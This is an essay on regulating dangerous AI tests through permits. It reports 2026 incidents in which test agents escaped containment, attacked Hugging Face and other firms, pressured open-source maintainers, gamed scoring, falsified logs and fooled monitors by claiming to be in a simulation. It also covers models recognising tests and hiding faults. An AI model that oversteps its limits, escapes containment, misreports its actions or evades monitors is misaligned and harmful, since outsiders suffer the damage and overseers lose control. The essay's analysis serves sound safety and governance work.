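Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. Kaur gives the example of an attack method that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptably safe ones. One failed attempt with that method is as informative as about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a 1-in-1,000 fault. A method that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model has a higher overall success rate, but its failure doesn't help the tester tell which kind they have. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one after reading the last answer, the whole sequence counts as one attempt.

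Testers need to try their method on a model they already know has the dangerous ability to find out how good the method is. This is some reason to permit the experiments that opponents would most like to refuse. For example, the version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained badly might help testers check whether their methods can detect that kind of bad behaviour. The permit would have to cover the risk of keeping such a model, but without the model, testers may not know whether a failed attack means that the ability is absent or that their method missed it.

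A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one. If testers can reproduce it, the model has the ability, and someone may be able to act on it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. AISI has found that agents' measured abilities rise when they are given more computing power, so a model that fails a test with a little may succeed with more.

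Success rates from different tests are also hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates can count as measurements of a system's safety. AISI's figures of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol support the claim that Astra attacked more often in those simulations, but not that 29.2% of its real users would see it attack someone.

Most of a test's value therefore comes from finding a fault that someone repairs. A clean result should barely change a regulator's mind about the risk of a rare disaster. A company that releases a model sooner because of a clean result could increase the danger, as in the last row of the table.

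### When a model hides a fault or recognises the test

Kaur's calculations mostly assume that a faulty model will show its fault at a steady rate. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider models that might hide their faults. A model that conceals a harmful goal whenever someone tests it will give the same answers as a model with no such goal, so testers can't tell the two apart no matter how many prompts they use.

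They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability, or to measure bias, but they object to using the same evidence to show that a model has no hidden goals or won't deceive anyone. They compared seven laws and other government frameworks with the access that outside testers normally get. In every case, that access was too limited to check all the claims the rules expect someone to verify.

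Testers already have reason to worry that models recognise tests. In a report quoted by thezvi, OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In April 2026 AISI described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw inside a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent worked out the organisation's name and the identity of one of its operators.

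A model that recognises a test could seem safer or more dangerous than it is. It might behave well because it expects someone to check, or do badly on purpose to hide an ability. It might also attack a simulated company more freely because it has noticed the company isn't real. AISI named this awareness as the main limitation of its Astra simulation, and thought it only "possible" that Astra would attempt the same attacks outside a simulation.

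AISI found that every model in its hacking tests sometimes cheated by taking forbidden or out-of-scope actions to reach its goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often didn't admit it when asked afterwards. If a model finds the answer by cheating, its score may overstate how well it could have done the intended task. But the cheating may be a more important finding than the score, so testers also need to read the record of what the model did.

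OpenAI acknowledged these limits in a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), made six days after publication. The company added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the evidence that the model recognised tests, and the limits of monitoring.

Looking inside a model may help testers detect deception. Researchers can train a simple detector, called a *linear probe*, on the numbers a model computes while it writes an answer. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which such probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Testers who use probes need access to the model's internals and examples of deception to train on, which outside testers rarely have. Seth and Sankarapu don't think the methods for studying a model's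 internals are mature enough to prove that it has no hidden goals, even when testers have that access.

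## Whether a dangerous test can be contained

A hacking test does little harm while it stays on the tester's own machines. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI each disclosed tests that had reached outsiders. AI agents broke into companies that had not agreed to take part or, in AISI's case, tried to trick members of the public into running malicious code.

### OpenAI's test and the Hugging Face break-in

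OpenAI ran two of its models as agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to measure how well they could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked without the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviewer that restrain its products. They had no direct internet connection, but they shared an internal service that supplied them with software. On 8 July they began using a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet.

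OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, even though agents recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their task.

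The agents seem to have mainly wanted to find out how OpenAI would score the exercises. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the exercises. But they expected the scoring software to check how they had got those answers, and they attacked a company to get round that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built one.

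Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also misused accounts and an application belonging to customers of other online services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company's later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

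Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the intruders on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach, and announced the break-in on the 16th without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July about other things its agents were doing. On the 20th, 12 days after the agents reached the internet, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

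OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the attack:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run that was probing the research network. They decided they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the shared service. OpenAI shut down the compromised copy, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, the day before agents got out again.

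Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

### Anthropic, Meta and their contractor

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for several developers. Anthropic had removed the filters and monitoring it uses in its products but kept the models' safety training. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

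On 30 July Anthropic reported break-ins at three organisations. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth case that its first search had missed. The four cases involved different models:

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and user data and deleted records.
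- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get into the company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

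Anthropic found the first three cases on 24 July and began notifying the victims on the 27th. The two victims it could reach hadn't noticed anything. The earliest of the three cases dated from April, but the January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months, until August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from ordinary training, and found no other case as serious.

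Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching live would have had plenty of time to intervene.

Meta disclosed its own case on 5 August. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave a Meta model internet access during a hacking test. The model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the victim's internal systems.

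Meta did not name the victim, and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". This makes it hard to tell how much damage the model did, or whether Meta noticed sooner than Anthropic.

Irregular played a part in both companies' cases, which is a problem for any regulator. A developer could pass an inspection of its own laboratory and then send its model to a contractor whose mistake affects several developers at once. In a statement reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular said that more capable models need more carefully controlled test environments and promised to publish a paper on what had happened.

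### AISI's tests on the live internet

AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they would have the resources a human attacker would have, including tools they could download. It had also switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July.

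Mythos 5 carried out 17 of those actions, most of them in one long sequence by a single agent. The agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then invented several people to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

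The agent also sent people files and messages to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run something harmful. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the code in a purpose-built secure environment. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise. Later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines, but by then the agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the test itself.

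AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect and that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result. An institute that relies on a volunteer to reject malicious code makes him part of its containment without asking him.

### What caused the failures

| Tester | How the agents reached outsiders | Who noticed first | Time before the tester knew |
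|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They broke through its isolation | Hugging Face | 12 days after they reached the internet |
| Anthropic | A mistake left Irregular's machines online | Anthropic, in a search of old records | About seven months in the oldest case |
| Meta | A mistake left Irregular's machines online | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| AISI | AISI had chosen to give them internet access | AISI's security team | Up to three days |

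The causes were less separate than the table suggests. Misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet, but not everything it did there. In July Anthropic said its cases were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. It now thinks that Claude's reasoning favoured whatever conclusion let Claude continue, and that Anthropic relied too heavily on Claude's account of its beliefs.

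Anthropic tested this by restarting Mythos 5 partway through the recorded run and changing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also reran the research model that had stopped its attack without being told to. In most reruns the model continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

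OpenAI's case depended much more on persistence. It had trained the research model to keep working on hard problems for a long time, and the agents rarely gave up. Of the 898 exercises, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to find the board and join in the longer OpenAI let them work.

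Obstacles to finishing the exercise also contributed to the other well-documented cases. Some of Anthropic's models turned to real companies after failing to reach the fictional target. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task, though other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. Testers need difficult exercises to find the limits of a model's ability, so they can't avoid such obstacles altogether. But they can check that an exercise has a solution before giving it to an agent.

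AISI allowed the agents internet access, which was common practice at the time. Its staff had judged the risk acceptable for older models and later admitted that they hadn't reviewed that judgement quickly enough as models improved. They also hadn't told the agents which online actions were forbidden, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

Monitoring can fail, as isolation can. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, an AI model that reviews records after a run, would have caught the break-ins. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation persuaded it too. When Anthropic hid those claims and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about half of them. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a different set of monitors to block escapes as they happen, and these caught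 the behaviour reliably.

OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records because they expected the scoring software to read them. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors see. The two findings may describe different copies of the records, and a regulator would need to know which copy it was getting.

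### Why the counts are not a failure rate

These figures don't show how likely a test is to escape. Anthropic's first report gives six bad runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI's gives 10 out of 122, or about 1 in 12. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, mostly because the two organisations were counting different things.

Anthropic counted runs from many kinds of test in which Claude might have reached the internet, and most of them may never have had a connection. AISI counted runs of one exercise in which every agent had a connection. AISI published its figures because something went wrong in that exercise, so they don't represent its tests in general.

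The rate also varied between models. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The other five models never did so in 44 runs. These figures are uncertain because some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. One bad run may therefore have made later ones more likely, in which case the ten bad runs are weaker evidence than ten independent ones would be.

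The same problem is worse in OpenAI's case. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but most never found the message board. Of the 1,200 agents on the board, 700 joined the attack. The agents there were reading each other's messages, so the attack is closer to one failure than to 700 when estimating how often containment fails.

The counts could also be too low. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, and two of its victims had noticed nothing. A developer that hasn't searched its records has no incidents to report, so the companies with the longest lists may be the ones that looked hardest. The figures show that containment failed at several capable organisations within a few months, but a regulator can't use them to estimate the chance that it will fail in the next test.

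### What a permit cannot authorise

A permit gives the tester only the state's permission. A regulator's approval of OpenAI's test would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because only Hugging Face could consent to a test on its own servers.

Parliament can override a computer owner's wishes. It lets the intelligence agencies hack computers under a warrant, for example, but only for limited purposes and normally with a judge's approval. It would be much harder to justify a law that let a company break into a bystander's computer to test its own product.

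In *Barr v Biffa Waste Services* (2012), the English Court of Appeal held that a waste company's environmental permit to run a landfill site did not take away its neighbours' right to sue over the smell. A court might well treat an AI testing permit in the same way unless the Act behind it clearly removed that right.

### Who could be liable

An AI agent itself can't commit an offence under the Computer Misuse Act. According to a commentary published by Mondaq, the Act applies to a "person" and requires intention. English law treats companies, but not AI systems, as persons.

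The people who run a test are persons under the law, but they may not have the state of mind that a crime requires. OpenAI's engineers meant their agents to attack targets in an exercise and didn't know that the agents were attacking Hugging Face. If an engineer saw agents inside someone else's server and left them running, a prosecutor would have a much stronger case.

Staff who know that agents have escaped before, make a repair and carelessly restart the test are probably not committing a crime under the Act. Its offence of damaging a computer covers people who are reckless about the damage, but only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised. American law may leave a similar gap, since the CFAA punishes people who access a computer intentionally.

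A victim could sue for negligence instead. In Mondaq's example, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, fell below the proper standard and caused foreseeable harm. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, which might help it argue that the harm was unforeseeable. But it also said it expected such incidents to become more common, so a developer whose agents escaped after July 2026 would find that argument much harder to make. Even for the first attack, OpenAI might struggle to argue this, because its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May.

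A victim who proves fault might not recover much money. English courts generally don't award damages in negligence for purely financial losses, such as lost business and perhaps the cost of investigating a break-in. Deleted records may be easier to claim for, though the law on damage to data is unsettled. Hugging Face might also be able to sue for breach of contract, since OpenAI was its customer, but AISI's volunteer maintainer had no contract with anyone involved.

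Victims may also have to work out whom to sue. When a contractor makes the mistake, its agreement with the developer may determine which of them pays, but it doesn't bind the victim. AISI is part of the government, which people have been able to sue for negligence since 1947. A regulator that carelessly approved a test would be hard to sue successfully, because English courts rarely hold regulators liable for harm done by the companies they supervise. The developer could cite the approval as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, so a permit could leave victims slightly worse off unless the law provided otherwise.

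None of this helps a victim who doesn't know about the attack. Two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into found out only because Anthropic told them.

### Investigations so far

Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Some commentators suspected that the incidents were publicity stunts to show off powerful models, but Hugging Face's report to law enforcement makes it hard to believe that the company was taking part in one.

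The public accounts mostly describe testers and victims working together on repairs rather than going to court. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their evidence, and Anthropic offered help to the companies it had reached. Cooperation may suit a firm that wants to stay on good terms with a leading AI developer, but a small business with no such relationship might prefer compensation.

METR has become the main outside investigator. OpenAI gave Wijk and his two colleagues six days on its premises and about 1,300 transcripts. They had to analyse the transcripts largely with AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could say whether any important removal lacked an agreed description. They admitted they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but stood by their conclusions.

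The investigation concentrated on the agents' behaviour. It did not cover the earlier training incidents or how OpenAI had investigated, so it explains little about why staff let the tests continue after the warnings. A court would need to know that to decide whether OpenAI had been negligent.

Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks, wide access to transcripts, and the right to hear confidential information from employees. AISI also intends to have METR review its case. METR wants investigations to trace bad behaviour back to the training that caused it, which could take months, according to The Decoder. In all these cases, METR needs permission from the organisation it investigates.

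### Should the tests stop, or should someone have to approve them?

The year's failures can be read as evidence that nobody can run these tests safely yet. The organisations that failed were among the most experienced in the world. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw that even the software's maker didn't know about, so an inspector would probably have missed it too. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot".

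A model's own restraint may not provide much protection. When Anthropic simulated part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Testers who had to rely on a model's restraint would still be taking a serious risk.

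The other reading is that the tests were dangerous because no outsider had to check them. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat from Delaware, took this view in a letter about Meta's case (Senator Blunt Rochester's office, 2026). She called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and wanted federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure.

Her argument fits the Irregular cases well. Anthropic and Irregular each failed to check whether the machines were online, and a competent outsider would have asked for proof that they were offline. It also fits part of OpenAI's case. An inspector might not have found the unknown flaw, but if OpenAI had needed permission to restart after 5 July, someone would have had to explain why agents that had just taken over a shared service were unlikely to do it again.

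AISI's case is the hardest one for people who trust official approval, because the government's own experts knowingly chose the settings that caused the trouble. A British regulator deciding in early July whether those settings were safe would probably have asked AISI for advice. Approval helps only if the approver knows more than the tester, or at least has less reason to go ahead with the test.

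Stopping every hacking test would be excessive on this evidence, since Anthropic's simulations of the break-ins gave useful results without involving anyone outside the test. The case for refusing permission is much stronger when a test combines a capable agent, disabled safeguards and a live connection, because the 2026 failures show that even a small error can affect outsiders.

Both readings depend on people being able to tell beforehand which runs are dangerous. OpenAI traces the events that led to the message board back to 8 May, when an agent in training was asked to complete a spreadsheet. The task linked to files the agent couldn't open, so the agent tried to break through the shared service to reach them. Four days later, another agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note on the service asking other agents for it. A rule that applied only to hacking tests,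 whether it banned them or required a permit, would not have covered either task.

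## The conditions a workable permit would need

A permit for dangerous AI tests could borrow a good deal from CBEST, a scheme that the Bank of England and Britain's other financial regulators have used since 2014. The regulators have banks hire professional hackers to try to break into the live systems behind the banks' most important services. The regulators supervise these tests, and nearly all of the bank's staff know nothing about them.

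### How regulators supervise attacks on banks

According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulators agree on a list of firms to test, although a firm can also volunteer, and an incident may prompt a test. The regulator picks the services to cover, and the firm proposes the computer systems behind them. The two sides agree on what the attackers should try to do, such as stealing data or making a service unavailable.

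Two independent companies carry out the test. One studies who might attack the bank and how, and the other attacks it. The bank hires them, but the Bank of England must accredit them first. The attackers also need permission for every system in scope, because without it they could be breaking the Computer Misuse Act.

Inside the bank, only a small *control group* of senior people knows about the test. The group can stop the test at any time if it fears damage. It may let the attackers reach a position from which they could destroy something, provided they stop there. The bank agrees on a repair plan with the regulator, which then tracks the repairs for six to 12 months or longer. There is no pass or fail grade. The Bank of England says a test takes nine to 12 months on average.

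The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a similar framework that national authorities can choose to adopt. Banks normally wait three years between tests. Authorities should check national law before they start, because the testers may collect employees' passwords or send people into the bank under false identities.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes tests of this kind compulsory for the most important financial firms. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that Articles 26 and 27 require a test at least every three years and that the ECB is in charge of tests at the most significant banks. Banks can use TIBER-EU as a handbook, but the ECB (2025) says that only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding.

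The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains those standards. Authorities must require tests from the largest banks, payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, and several other kinds of firm, unless an assessment shows that a test isn't justified. The bank's management approves the scope, and then the authority does. A team of outside attackers needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, five references, and insurance. A bank can use its own staff if the authority agrees, but it must hire outsiders for every third test. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, with weekly reports to the control team and the authority. The head of the control team can suspend the attack if it threatens data, property or services.

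Afterwards the authority issues an attestation that lists the dates of the test, the parts of the business it covered, whether the bank used its own testers, and the documents the authority examined. The attestation doesn't certify that the bank is secure. An AI regulator would do well to copy this, because a company has less excuse to speed up a release if the document records only that a test was done properly.

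There is more evidence that regulators can run these tests than that the tests make banks safer. In its *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), the Bank of England says CBEST makes important firms more resilient, but it is judging its own scheme.

### What carries over to AI

Much of the procedure would transfer easily, including a written scope, vetted testers and a repair plan. So would the rule that each side must report the other for cheating. Under CBEST, the attackers must tell the regulator if the bank pressures them to produce a good result, and the bank must report attackers who manipulate the process. A similar rule would give a contractor that tests models for several AI companies some protection against pressure from its own customers.

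A permit would have to give someone besides the developer the power to stop the test. A bank that agrees to an attack on its own systems suffers if the attack goes wrong, so it has a strong reason to stop it. But when an AI agent escapes, the damage falls mainly on people who never agreed to the test.

Bank tests also use human attackers, who understand the scope and can go to prison for ignoring it. There are usually only a few of them, and they work slowly enough for weekly reports to be useful. Anthropic's bad runs in 2026 took hours, so a weekly report could have come after the damage. The European standards require testers to use "scope and date kill switches", which suit AI agents rather well. These presumably disable the testers' tools outside the agreed systems or after the agreed date.

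Banks don't tell their defenders about security tests in advance, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual. An AI test should ideally be hidden from the model instead, and the people watching the model should know as much as possible.

### An application for a hacking test

Suppose Parliament required a permit for hacking tests that use a frontier model with its safeguards off. A developer applies for one to test whether its unreleased model can take over a company's network without human help. It proposes 200 runs of up to 20 hours each against a practice network of 40 machines, which a contractor will build. It also wants the model to have internet access so that it can download the tools a real attacker would use.

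The permit should name the company, the contractor, the version of the model and a senior employee responsible for the test. Section 111 already authorises particular people for CSAM tests, and every European bank test has a named person in charge. Naming the contractor makes the contractor part of the inspection.

The permit should state a purpose precise enough to limit what the developer does. For example, a developer might first write that it wants to understand its model's hacking abilities, which would justify almost any experiment. If the regulator objects, the developer could instead ask whether the model can take over a specific network in at least 1 run in 20, and promise to delay the release and strengthen its filters if it can.

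### Why a safer test would not do

An applicant should have to show that it tried safer tests and that they left an important question unanswered. OpenAI took a similar approach to training during the slowdown it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run while it did smaller-scale training and tests to check the model's behaviour.

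In the invented case, the regulator tells the developer to start with a network of three machines. If the model can't take over three, there is little reason to test it on 40. The developer must also prove that the larger exercise can be solved, since agents that can't finish a task may look for a way around it.

The precise purpose also reduces the number of runs. If the model's true success rate were 1 in 20 and the runs were independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be less than 5% (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Sixty runs are therefore enough to make that success rate unlikely if they all fail, so the regulator refuses the other 140.

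The regulator also refuses internet access, because the developer can copy the tools onto the practice network beforehand. The developer fairly objects that real attackers can search for help as they go, so the test may understate what the model can do. The regulator can allow for this when interpreting the result, but it can't undo an attack on another company.

### Containment and safety cases

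Containment should be stronger when the danger is greater. Biologists already do this, with four levels of laboratory for increasingly dangerous organisms. OpenAI now believes that frontier models cannot be trained responsibly with live internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it describes limiting what each agent may do on its computer, separating the agent's work from the underlying machine, and cutting the whole cluster off from the internet.

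A *safety case* is meant to show whether these measures are enough for a particular test, which a regulator's checklist would not do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to building a model as well as releasing it.

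OpenAI took up the idea of safety cases on 29 September 2026, when it proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour as they improve. By 18 November, it was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

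A regulator should ask for a safety case written for the specific test rather than accept a document the company wrote for another purpose, which may not cover that test. The September guidelines covered reinforcement learning but not deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with its duties under Californian and EU law, applies to models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

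The developer in the example has to support one main claim, that no agent will affect a computer outside the practice network. It breaks this into three smaller ones:

- Agents can't reach the internet.
- If an agent breaks out of its own machine, a monitor will stop the run within a minute.
- Nothing the agents can reach contains a password or key that works anywhere else.

For each claim, the developer provides evidence and states its assumptions. To support the first claim, it reports that an outside engineer spent a week trying to get out and failed. But it assumes that the internal service supplying software to the agents has no unknown flaw, which nobody can prove. When the regulator asks what would happen if that assumption were wrong, the developer decides to replace the service with a read-only copy of the software on each machine. Writing out the argument exposed a weakness that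 a "network isolated" checklist item might have hidden.

Safety cases can also give false confidence, particularly when they combine several protections. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 50 chance of escaping, and the monitor misses 1 escape in 20. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 1 in 1,000. But an agent that is good at escaping may also be good at fooling the monitor. If the monitor missed nearly every real escape, the chance would stay close to 1 in 50. The developer should have to justify assuming that the failures are independent, and a regulator that can't judge the justification should assume the higher chance.

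### Someone who can stop the run

OpenAI's September guidelines recommend live monitoring that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses a run before it does harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company now monitors all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. In the invented case, 60 runs of 20 hours make 1,200 hours, so monitoring would use about as much computing power as another 240 hours of agent work, which a company that can afford the test can also afford.

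OpenAI's system alerts OpenAI's own staff, who might hesitate to stop an expensive run. The permit should also require an observer who works for the regulator or an accredited auditor, can shut down the machines, and can't be dismissed by the developer. The automatic pause should come first because agents act faster than people. Restarting after a serious alarm should require the regulator's consent.

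The regulator should also test the monitor. The developer could run it on 50 recordings of escapes, including some from the 2026 incidents, with and without the agent's explanations of its actions. The version without explanations is important because Anthropic's monitor had treated Claude's claims to be in a simulation as true. Even if the monitor catches all 50 escapes, it could still miss nearly 6% of similar ones, at the usual 95% confidence level.

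OpenAI has since suggested that developers should provide this kind of evidence before building more powerful systems. Under its 30 November proposal, they would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This measure may help companies compare models, but a permit for a hacking test would need evidence about hacking agents in particular.

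### The results and the people who handle them

The rules on results have to make the developer destroy anything a criminal could use but keep enough evidence for investigators, and these aims conflict. Testers in European bank tests must securely delete stolen passwords and remove any malware they installed. The Bank of England also has personal information and technical details removed from reports before the regulator sees them, so that a leak from the regulator would do less damage.

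Testers should keep transcripts after an AI test ends. Anthropic found its earliest break-in only by searching old transcripts. OpenAI recommends keeping them in write-once storage, which nobody can edit afterwards. This also guards against agents that try to falsify their records.

The example permit requires the developer to keep transcripts for two years in encrypted, write-once storage that isn't connected to the internet, and two people must agree before anyone opens them. The developer must remove working attack code from the readable copies and destroy it once the flaws are repaired. The regulator receives a summary that explains what the model did, but not in enough detail for anyone to repeat it.

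A CSAM test would need stricter rules. The tester could keep the prompts, the scores and a digital fingerprint of each image, and delete the images as soon as someone had checked the scores.

Staff most obviously need care in CSAM testing, for which the UK government has already promised expert advice. In a hacking test, the main problems are tiredness and pressure from managers. The permit limits monitoring shifts to eight hours and forbids the developer from punishing anyone who stops a run in good faith, even if it was a false alarm. Otherwise, a tired engineer who feared punishment might wait to be certain before stopping a run.

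### Reporting incidents by a deadline

On 9 October 2026, the American Super Intelligence Force said developers must report security incidents involving their AI models, though the demand didn't appear to have legal force yet. The task force could model a deadline on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

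A reporting deadline is of little use if companies disagree about what counts as an incident. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* describes an OpenAI proposal for common severity levels and reporting thresholds. OpenAI stressed that its standards wouldn't automatically lead to licensing or approval requirements, so the company may support compulsory reports without supporting permits. Reports alone would help regulators prevent later accidents, but a permit requirement could also let them stop a dangerous test before it caused an accident.

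The developer in the example must report any contact with an outside computer to the regulator and the computer's owner within 24 hours. It has 72 hours to report a near miss, such as an agent that escapes its own machine but not the building.

Both deadlines would fail if they began only when the developer noticed an incident, because a developer that didn't look for incidents would never be late. The permit therefore also requires the developer to search the records of each run within two days. The search must cover more than the monitor's alarms, since the monitor may have missed the incident.

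### Paying for damage

The European standards require outside testers to have insurance against misconduct and negligence. This protects banks fairly well, since they have a contract with the testers. It would give less protection to a stranger whose server an AI agent had damaged, because such insurance normally pays only if the insured person is legally liable, and negligence may be hard to prove.

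The permit should make the holder pay for damage to outsiders even if the holder was not careless. Britain does this for nuclear sites, whose operators must pay for injury and damage without proof of fault and must have insurance or other funds to cover it. In the invented case, the developer has to cover £100 million of damage, including the victim's costs of investigating the break-in. If an insurer thought there was a 1 in 200 chance of losing the full amount, the premium would have to be more than £500,000.

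Insurers may refuse to sell this cover. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have been asking governments about excluding AI risks from their policies. The researchers want governments to decide quickly, and to require AI companies to hold explicit cover for these risks before they can win public contracts. If nobody would insure the test, the developer could deposit the money instead. A regulator should also ask why the insurers refused, since they may have noticed something it missed.

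### Repairs and an expiry date

Testing is worth the risk only if someone acts on the results. After a European bank test, the bank has to describe each weakness, find its root cause, name the people who will repair it and say when they expect to finish. It must also explain the risk of leaving the weakness unrepaired.

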